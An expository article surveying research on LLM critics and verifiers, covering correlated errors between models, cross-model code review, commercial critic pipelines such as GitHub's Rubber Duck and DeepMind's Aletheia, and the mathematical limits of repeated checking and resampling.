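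### A stronger critic or a different one?

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows the role of ability more clearly because each of two models reviewed both its own code and the other's. Claude Opus 4.7 was the better programmer. The table shows how many failing programs each review fixed and how many working ones it broke.

| Generator | Critic | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
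| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

A different critic did not always beat self-critique. Claude, the stronger model, improved GPT-5.5's code, but GPT-5.5's reviews left Claude's programs significantly worse than they were without any review. GPT-5.5's reviews of its own code produced a net gain of 15 programs, and using Claude as the critic instead raised this only to 21.

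The final success rates of the two cross-model pairings did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests, so this result doesn't prove that the order of the models matters. But it fits the earlier formula for revision, in which the same critic is more likely to do harm when the generator is more accurate.

### The formula for shared errors

An outside critic is most valuable when it rejects mistakes the generator would miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It uses the share of false claims each model accepts, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*. If the correlation is 0, knowing that one model accepted a false claim does not help predict whether the other will.

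If the errors were independent, both models would accept a false claim with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Correlation adds the covariance of the two errors, which is *ρ* times the product of their standard deviations. An event that happens with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)], so

shared acceptance = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]√[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 0.020. The total can't exceed 5%, since the better model accepts only 5% of false claims.

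| Correlation | False claims that both models accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | About 2.5% | About 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

Even a moderate correlation makes shared errors about five times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. But the formula also shows why choosing a critic only for being different can be a mistake. Suppose the generator's error rate is 10%. If a critic has an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.36 with the generator, both models err on 2.9% of claims. If the critic has a lower correlation of 0.26 but an error rate of 10%, both err on 3.3%. The second critic lets more false claims through, despite its lower correlation, because it is less accurate.

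Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open models from five families. They gave pairs of models the same true and false claims and read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

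Part of the reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of shared acceptance. The other half, *p*₁*p*₂, depends only on accuracy. Two of the five families also had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, the second probe gave 8.4% both within and across families. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so the developer is a poor guide to which two models will work well together.

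Both models in this experiment judged fixed claims, and neither checked the other's work. In practice, a critic reads an answer the generator chose, often with a persuasive argument for it. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more strongly correlated then, but they did not test this.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The user asks each model separately, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do so, they share at least one error. The method can't detect the more common case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that typical pairs of models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions revealed only 2 to 11%. These figures come from the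 models' direct answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that their mistakes often coincide. On the HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

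Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Switching to another leading developer's model may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The judge model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A critic that solves the problem and compares its answer with the original will make both errors.

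When most models make the same mistake, a majority vote repeats it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote also included much weaker models, which would have lowered its score even without shared mistakes.

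Whether two models gave similar answers depended more on their ability than on their developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss of independence. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth this many independent votes:

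effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

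Mistakes had a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike, raising the average correlation to 0.46. Some answers counted as mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

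These results come from models that answered separately. A critic sees the generator's reasoning, so it may notice a faulty step in a problem it couldn't have solved. Kohli warns that correlations could differ in code review and other open-ended work.

### Does some other model know the answer?

If every available model makes the same mistake, changing the critic won't help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an exact limit. If *β* is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, a system that returns one of the models' answers can't have an accuracy above 1 − *β*, however well it chooses.

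The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this limit. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In one case, a different pair of models gets each of the first three questions wrong, and all three models get the fourth right. In another, just one model gets each of the first three questions wrong, a different one each time, and all three get the fourth wrong. In both cases, any two models are wrong together on exactly one question, so their correlations are identical. But a perfect selector would get all four questions right in the first case and only three in the second.

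Chen first reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). An audit in September 2026 found that all 17 apparent failures were evaluation errors, such as reference answers in a form that no response could match. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), Chen's updated account, corrects the figure to 0 of 330. It also reports that, for each of 54 difficult science questions, at least one model found the answer without seeing answer options. Mistakes common to all 67 models are therefore rare on these tests, although two particular models may still share many.

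At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, but this is weak evidence of what the models know, because 15 independent random guessers choosing among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Chen's results on mathematics and on science questions without answer options are better evidence, because a lucky guess is much less likely. They suggest that some available model can usually answer such questions correctly. To benefit, the pipeline also has to select the right answer, and the majority vote on Colombian law failed to do so on many questions that the best model had answered correctly.

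## How large are the gains in working pipelines?

Several companies sell AI tools with a built-in critic, and researchers have built similar systems to write mathematical proofs and extract facts from medical papers. Most published figures come from the people who built the systems, some of whom also sell them.

### Rubber Duck

GitHub added a critic called Rubber Duck to its Copilot coding agent in April 2026. In the version GitHub tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned and wrote the code, and GPT-5.4 reviewed it.

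According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent hands its plan, code or tests to the critic, usually after planning a large change, partway through a complicated one, or after writing tests. It can also ask for a review when it keeps failing. The critic can read the project's files but can't edit them. It reports each problem with a suggested fix, and separates problems that would make the work fail from less serious ones. The main agent then decides what to change. In one test, the critic found that a new task scheduler would start and immediately exit without running anything. In another, it found a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which silently dropped three of four categories from every search.

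GitHub, which sells the product, reports results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems from real open-source projects. Adding the critic to Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. The critic raised Sonnet's score by 3.8% on problems that involve at least three files and normally take at least 70 steps, and by 4.8% on the hardest problems.

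Both figures can be true because the gap between the two Claude models is small. If a gain of 3.8 percentage points closes 74.7% of the gap, the whole gap is about 5.1 points (3.8/0.747). The real gap was probably smaller, because the 74.7% seems to cover the whole benchmark, and the critic helped most on difficult problems. "3.8% higher" could also mean 3.8% of Sonnet's score, and then a score of 40% would rise only to 41.5%. GitHub's announcement doesn't give the scores.

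The pipeline would have closed only 35% of a 5.1-point gap if it had scored two points lower by chance, and 114% if it had scored two points higher.

GitHub credits the gain to using a critic from a different model family, but its figures can't show this. They include no results for GPT-5.4 working alone, which might have beaten the pair, or for a fresh Sonnet session as the critic. In Song's 900 reviews, GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a fresh Claude session at finding errors in Claude's work. GitHub also didn't report an equal-compute comparison, such as giving Sonnet a second attempt.

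In May 2026, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions in which GPT writes the code, and upgraded the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. It published no new scores with the change. Soon afterwards, at Microsoft's Build conference, it released Rubber Duck to all users of the tool. The closest independent evidence is *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, which paired models from the same two families and found that GPT-5.5's reviews broke more of Claude Opus 4.7's programs than they fixed. Copilot's main agent can ignore bad advice and run tests, so it may avoid some of that damage, but the result is a reason to test the newer pairings separately.

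GitHub has since moved to larger combinations of models. *Project HydraFusion* (GitHub, 2026) reports that multi-model workflows matched or exceeded Claude Opus 5 in GitHub's offline tests, at a lower estimated cost. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tier of Copilot's code review that runs eight review agents and combines their findings.

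### Checking Olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems that require full proofs, so a lucky final answer earns little. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both generator and critic. They tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search or other tools. The pipeline has six steps:

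1. The generator writes a proof, with instructions to admit failure rather than hide a gap.
2. The generator reviews and improves its own proof. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens in the first step, so this step gives it room to continue.
3. The critic checks every step and lists the problems. A critical error breaks the argument, while a justification gap is a step that may be true but needs more support.
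4. An optional second look removes false alarms from the list.
5. The generator revises the proof and returns it to the critic.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes all of five separate checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

A proof might argue that if *A* > *B* and *C* > *D*, then *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. This is false, since 5 > 4 and 10 > 1, but 5 − 10 < 4 − 1. The critic should mark the step as a critical error and skip everything that depends on it, but still check the independent parts of the proof. It has instructions not to repair the step. The generator then looks for another argument, and the critic checks the new version from the beginning.

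Requiring five clean checks makes the critic very strict. Pandit and colleagues, using different problems and instructions, measured a catch rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If five verdicts with those rates were independent, almost no wrong proofs would pass all five, but only 35% of correct proofs would. At that rate, a pipeline that discarded every rejected proof would lose most of its correct ones. Huang and Yang's pipeline instead sends rejected proofs back for revision, often to explain a step more clearly.

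The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models, which Huang and Yang report as a score of about 86%. The baseline comes from MathArena, a group that tests models on recent competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one for human grading. The baseline scores were 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

That baseline is much harder to beat than a single answer, but the comparison doesn't hold compute equal. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution, and each run included many rounds of checking and revision. The scores also don't show how much of the gain came from criticism and how much from the extra thinking in the second step.

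MathArena later tested the pipeline itself, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone, and ranked third among 434 human participants. Huang and Yang had released their code before the competition took place, so they couldn't have tuned the pipeline to its problems. This is the best independent evidence of a large gain from a working critic, although the test compared the pipeline only with the model on its own.

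### Aletheia

Google DeepMind built a similar loop, called Aletheia, for research mathematics. The same Gemini model works as generator, verifier and reviser (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). In Google DeepMind's (2026) description of the loop, a correct proof goes straight to the user, a proof with minor faults goes to the reviser, and a proof with a critical flaw sends the generator back to the start. If the verifier accepts nothing before the attempts run out, Aletheia gives no solution.

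Feng and colleagues found that when they separated a finished proof from the thinking that produced it, the model could find flaws it had missed while writing the proof. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

The baseline was Gemini Deep Think, which explores many lines of thought in parallel. It used the same underlying model as Aletheia and, in its largest runs, more computation. On 30 Olympiad-style problems, human experts gave Aletheia 93%. Deep Think's score rose with computation to a maximum of 90%, so the loop added only about three points to its best score. Huang and Yang's gains were much larger, but they started from weaker models. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Google DeepMind improved Deep Think so that it needed about a hundredth of the computation to reach a given score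 on these problems.

Aletheia also beat Deep Think on a set of doctoral-level exercises. It answered fewer than 60% of them, and more than 82% of its answers were right. Feng and colleagues think many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, because checking proofs takes them so much time.

Another comparison exaggerates Aletheia's advantage because the researchers chose only problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved 8 of these 13 problems, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, despite using about twice as much computation. It might have solved other Erdős problems that Aletheia missed.

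In the same project, the verifier let many errors through. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems and returned 212 answers. Mathematicians could clearly judge 200 of these, and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 correctly solved a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The verifier still reduced the number of answers the mathematicians had to check from 700 to 212.

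Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, tested a later version on ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. They ran it with two Gemini models, and both runs answered the same six problems. Most experts judged four answers right in one run and five in the other. Each of the six problems had a right answer in at least one run, but the researchers used their own expertise to choose between the two runs' answers. The best publicly available models had solved two of the ten problems without a special pipeline.

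Before submitting the answers, the researchers ran one more automatic check on them. It removed a wrong answer to a seventh problem. It also classified one run's proof for problem 7 as fixable and revised it, but experts found the revision still had a critical flaw.

*QED* (2026), an open-source system, reports a much stricter verifier. Its designers separated the generator from the verifier because a shared context had led to circular reasoning. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs of research problems, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. With so few accepted proofs, however, the verifier would have about a 5% chance of a perfect record even if 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong. This result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

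### When a program gives the verdict

Unlike all these critics, the proof checker Lean uses fixed rules to check each step of a proof written in a formal language. Huang and Yang contrast their pipeline with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean and contributed to a silver-medal performance at the 2024 Olympiad.

The accept-or-redraw formula shows why a checker that never accepts an invalid proof matters so much on hard problems. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of a generator's proofs is right. With GPT-5's rates from Pandit and colleagues' test (a catch rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 14%), only 1.4% of accepted proofs would be right. With a catch rate of 100%, every accepted proof is valid, and the generator can keep trying for as long as someone will pay for the computation.

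*Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes formal checking from the review in systems such as Danus and Ansatz, where a language model approves intermediate results that later attempts can use. If the reviewer approves a false result, every proof that relies on it contains the same mistake.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. It would have accepted formal versions of Aletheia's 50 correct proofs of misread Erdős problems. Someone still has to compare the statement with the original question, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. As Huang and Yang point out, formal proofs are also long and hard for most mathematicians to read.

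### Filtering claims from medical papers

When a model extracts claims from a document, the critic can compare each claim with the text. Assi, Karabadji and colleagues, in *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tested this on 75 summaries of medical papers. The generator listed relations between genes, diseases and drugs. The same model then checked whether the text explicitly supported each relation, and the pipeline discarded any that failed. For example, the generator turned a statement that doctors do not recommend metformin for certain patients into the claim that metformin treats them. The critic detected the negation and removed the claim.

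The study's headline result, a 58.5% cut in false positives (wrong relations that remain in the output), comes from Llama 3.2, a small model given no examples in its instructions. As in Song's experiment, F1 combines precision (the share of extracted relations that are right) and recall (the share of right relations that the model extracts).

| Llama 3.2 | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
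|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1,089 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| Instructions only, then critic | 452 | 7.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| One worked example | 395 | 13.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| One worked example, then critic | 234 | 18.2% | 8.3% | 11.4% |

The critic removed 58.5% of the wrong relations but also nearly a third of the right ones, so F1 hardly changed. Adding one worked example to the instructions removed more false positives than the critic, without losing any recall. The example mainly taught the model which labels to use. Many of the relations counted as errors were true but had labels that weren't in the answer key, such as "results in" instead of "positive correlation".

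In a study by Assi and colleagues, the gain from adding a critic varied widely between two frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's critic removed 92.6% of false positives and raised precision from 33.1% to 74.1%, the largest improvement in the study. Gemini 3 Pro's critic removed only 10.9% of false positives and raised precision from 38.3% to 39.9%. Assi and colleagues conclude that frontier models gain less from a critic, which fits the Gemini result but not the Claude one.

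However, the critic also discarded more than half of Claude's correct relations. The percentages imply that Claude first extracted about 142 relations, 47 of them correct, and that the critic kept only about 27, 20 of them correct. F1 therefore fell from about 12% to 6%. Such a strict filter might suit a medical database where a false entry does serious harm, but a researcher who wants to find every known drug interaction would be better off without it.

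The critic roughly doubled the computing time. The best language model in the study, Gemini, reached an F1 of about 31%, while older, specialised models trained on hundreds of labelled documents score above 60%.

### Microsoft's Critique

Research reports are harder to check than extracted claims, because a report can be accurate and still leave out something important. Microsoft added a review step called Critique to its Copilot Researcher tool in March 2026. According to Microsoft, GPT writes the report and Claude checks the reliability of its sources, its completeness and the evidence for each key claim. Claude then revises the report itself.

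Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Researcher, with a critic, scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Perplexity's product was the best system in the original DRACO paper. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) reported this as a 13.8% gain from adding the critic, but the two products differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure what the critic adds.

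Microsoft also compared Researcher with and without Critique. Adding the critic raised scores by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, all statistically significant. Factual accuracy improved least of these three, and much of the gain was in breadth, depth and presentation.

*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, whose own product ranked first in it. A language model grades each report against about 39 criteria, roughly half of them factual. Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Models tend to give higher scores to text from their own family, so this could have helped Researcher's GPT drafts against Perplexity's Claude-based reports. The critic's instructions also resemble the grading criteria, so some of the gain may come from writing reports in a form that scores well.

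In DRACO's results, with Gemini as the judge, upgrading from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 raised the score by 13.1 points when the model worked alone with search and coding tools, but by only 3.3 points inside Perplexity's research system. The system had apparently already supplied much of what the better model added.

Axios reports that Critique adds only about 20% to the cost of a query. A related feature, Council, has two models write complete reports and a third summarise where they differ. It costs about 2.5 times as much as using a single model.

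### Comparing the gains

| Pipeline | Generator and critic | After a criticism | Baseline | With the critic | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber Duck | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Generator decides what to change | Sonnet alone | 3.8% higher on difficult problems | Seller |
| Olympiad pipeline | Same model | Generator revises | Best of 32 answers: 21 to 38% | About 86% | Its designers |
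| Same pipeline, university contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles | Generator revises | Gemini alone: 57.7% | 94.5% | MathArena |
| Aletheia, Olympiad-style problems | Same Gemini model | Revise or start again | Deep Think: up to 90% | 93% | Seller |
| Biomedical filter, no example | Llama 3.2 in both roles | Discard the claim | F1 of 6.4% | F1 of 7.0% | Its designers |
| Critique | GPT, Claude | Critic rewrites the report | Researcher without Critique | 2.6 to 3.3 points higher on each of three measures | Seller |

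The largest gains came from models that checked their own work, so a pipeline doesn't need a second model family to benefit. In these cases, the generator often failed, but the critic could still recognise a good proof. Llama also often failed to extract relations, but it was nearly as bad at judging them. Aletheia's verifier was much better, but few of Deep Think's Olympiad solutions needed improvement.

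These critics all looked for errors of any kind, such as broken inferences, unsupported claims or bugs. None was designed to remove cognitive biases, so their gains show the value of general error-checking rather than debiasing.

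## How far can repeated checking go with fixed models?

If one review helps, a user can run a hundred without retraining any model. The best argument that repeated review could greatly raise capability comes from long tasks, where a single uncorrected mistake can ruin hours of work.

### Small error rates and long tasks

As Sinha, Arun and colleagues show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the earlier arithmetic for tasks that a single uncorrected error ruins also gives the longest task that a model can complete with success rate *s*. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps is

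*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

When errors are rare, this length is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate. A critic that catches and repairs a share *r* of the errors therefore multiplies the length by 1/(1 − *r*). Tasks can be twice as long if the critic repairs half the errors, ten times as long if it repairs 90%, and a hundred times as long if it repairs 99%.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found signs that real agents fail in roughly this way. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and recorded which tasks AI agents could finish. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a person, and this fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, which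 is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person 59 minutes, so it should have a one-in-four chance with a task twice as long.

High reliability is much harder to reach. In Ord's model, the tasks an agent can complete 90% of the time are about a seventh as long as those it completes half the time, and for 99% they are about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would reach 99% only on tasks that take a human less than a minute. A critic that repaired 90% of Claude's errors would let it complete 90-minute tasks 90% of the time.

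METR found that the length of task agents could complete was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a critic that repaired half of all errors would be equal to seven months of progress, one that repaired 90% to almost two years, and one that repaired 99% to almost four. Ord also inferred from the data that agents were not very good at recovering from their earlier mistakes, which is the skill a critic would supply.

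In some models, early correction may help even more than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. A critic that corrected each total immediately would prevent some of those later mistakes.

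Reasoning models, however, did not have this weakness, and they could do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Prompting the other models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

### When the failure rate changes

If agents failed at a constant rate, the tasks they finish 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those they finish half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts them at a quarter to a sixth as long. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revised his view after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

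chance of success = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*]

Here *t* is the length of the task and *λ* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and he estimated 0.37 for people.

If a critic removes a share *r* of failures throughout a task, it multiplies the achievable task length by [1/(1 − *r*)]^(1/*k*), so the gain depends heavily on *k*.

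| Share of errors repaired | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | Constant (*k* = 1) | Rising failure rate (*k* = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 times as long | 2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 46 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 99% | About 2,150 | 100 | 18 |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't show which column is right. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent still completes many of the easy long tasks but almost none of the hard ones, so its average success rate levels off even if the failure rate within every task is constant or rising.

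Repeated runs of the same task give more information, because they show how much success depends on the task. Zhao calculates that earlier figures from such runs correspond to a *k* of about 1.6, the least favourable column in the table. The estimate assumes, among other things, that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. But in Zhao's four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared, largely because the prompt contained longer lists. If critics also do worse with longer material, the share of errors they repair will shrink as tasks grow.

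### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that error correction can let models complete much longer versions of at least one kind of task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks.

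MAKER gave each move to fresh sessions of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning. Each session saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept drawing answers until one of them led every other by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

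*p*^*k* / [*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*]

If each answer is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong move. The chance of completing a million moves without an error is then 34%, or 99% with a lead of four. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so the number of votes per step rises very slowly. In the actual run, MAKER used a lead of three and made no errors.

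These gains came from voting, and no critic read the answers for mistakes. The closest thing to a critic was a rule that discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format. Such responses were often a sign that the model had become confused, and discarding them made it less common for the first two answers to the same step to both be wrong.

Voting works here because the right move is the model's most common answer. If a model got one particular move right only 40% of the time and always gave the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer led by three votes would reduce its chance of success on that move to 23%. One such move among a million would probably ruin the solution. Even in this puzzle, where the steps are very similar, one step needed 18 rounds of votes for no obvious reason.

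The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the models never had to plan. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but defend the puzzle as a test of whether models can carry out instructions reliably. Few projects come divided into small steps that each have a single right answer. When an agent designs a medical trial, for example, the worst mistake may be in the plan.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

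MAKER applies an idea from the early days of computing. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable circuit when every part sometimes gives the wrong output.

Suppose three lines carry copies of the same signal, and each is wrong with probability *η*. At least two are wrong with probability

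*m* = 3*η*² − 2*η*³

A voting part outputs the majority value, but the part itself fails with probability *ε* and then outputs the opposite. The output is wrong if exactly one of these two things happens, so its error rate is

*ε*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *ε*)*m*

With signals that are wrong 10% of the time and voting parts that fail 1% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7%, a second to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1%. The error can't fall below 1%, because the last voting part still fails that often. Von Neumann got around this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines and treating the whole bundle as a single value. According to Leverentz and Thomas (2018) in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, enough redundancy can then drive the system's error rate towards zero.

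Repeated checking works only if the parts are reliable enough to begin with. In the three-line design, if voting parts fail more than one time in six, errors grow from one round to the next until the output is no better than a coin toss. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result, because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Reliable computing with unreliable parts also needs massive parallelism, and even stored information decays unless the system keeps correcting it (Gács, 1986).

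The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which was nearly true in MAKER. In two separate runs over a sample of 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. An ordinary program counted the votes, so that step did not fail. The assumption suits faulty switches, which fail at random moments, better than it suits critics. A model that has learned a false fact will accept it at every review, and other models that learned it from the same websites may accept it too.

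### Errors that every critic accepts

If every available critic misses the same 10% of a generator's errors, the achievable task length can't grow more than tenfold at a constant failure rate. Suppose each critic independently finds half of the other 90%, and the generator always repairs what they find. Tasks can then be 1.8 times as long with one critic, 4.7 times as long with three, and 9.9 times as long with ten.

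The same limit applies to filtering whole answers. Take a hard problem that the generator gets right 10% of the time, and critics that each accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The pipeline draws new answers until every critic accepts one. A single critic raises accuracy to 25%, by the formula given earlier for one verifier. If three critics judge independently, all of them accept a right answer with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a wrong one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Accuracy is then

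(0.1 × 0.729) / (0.1 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.027) = 75%

Three critics that always give the same verdict are no better than one, so accuracy stays at 25%. The table also includes a case between these extremes, in which all the critics accept the same one in ten wrong answers and judge every other answer independently.

| Critics that must all accept | Fully independent | Always agree | One wrong answer in ten fools them all |
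|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 42% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 25% | 28% |

In the last column, adding critics eventually lowers accuracy. Each extra critic rejects some right answers, but the most persuasive wrong answers always pass, so they make up a growing share of the accepted answers. Requiring a unanimous verdict makes sense only with a few critics, or with critics that rarely reject right answers. It also requires generating many answers, since ten fully independent critics would accept only about one in 29.

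Kohli's nine models, which were worth about two independent votes, suggest that real critics fall somewhere between the extremes. The design of the pipeline can make them still less independent. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, a worker, a verifier and a director reviewed in sequence, each seeing the previous conclusions, and the later stages simply agreed. Song does not treat this pilot as firm evidence, but hiding each critic's verdict from the others adds no expense.

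### Trying until something passes

A pipeline can also keep a single verifier and try more answers instead of adding critics. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how far this can go in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 programs for each short coding problem in a benchmark. The benchmark's ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs worked.

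One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list. It also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of them, the programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could let those models catch up.

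More attempts also made the accepted answers less reliable. Easy problems get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where the first answer to pass is more likely to be wrong.

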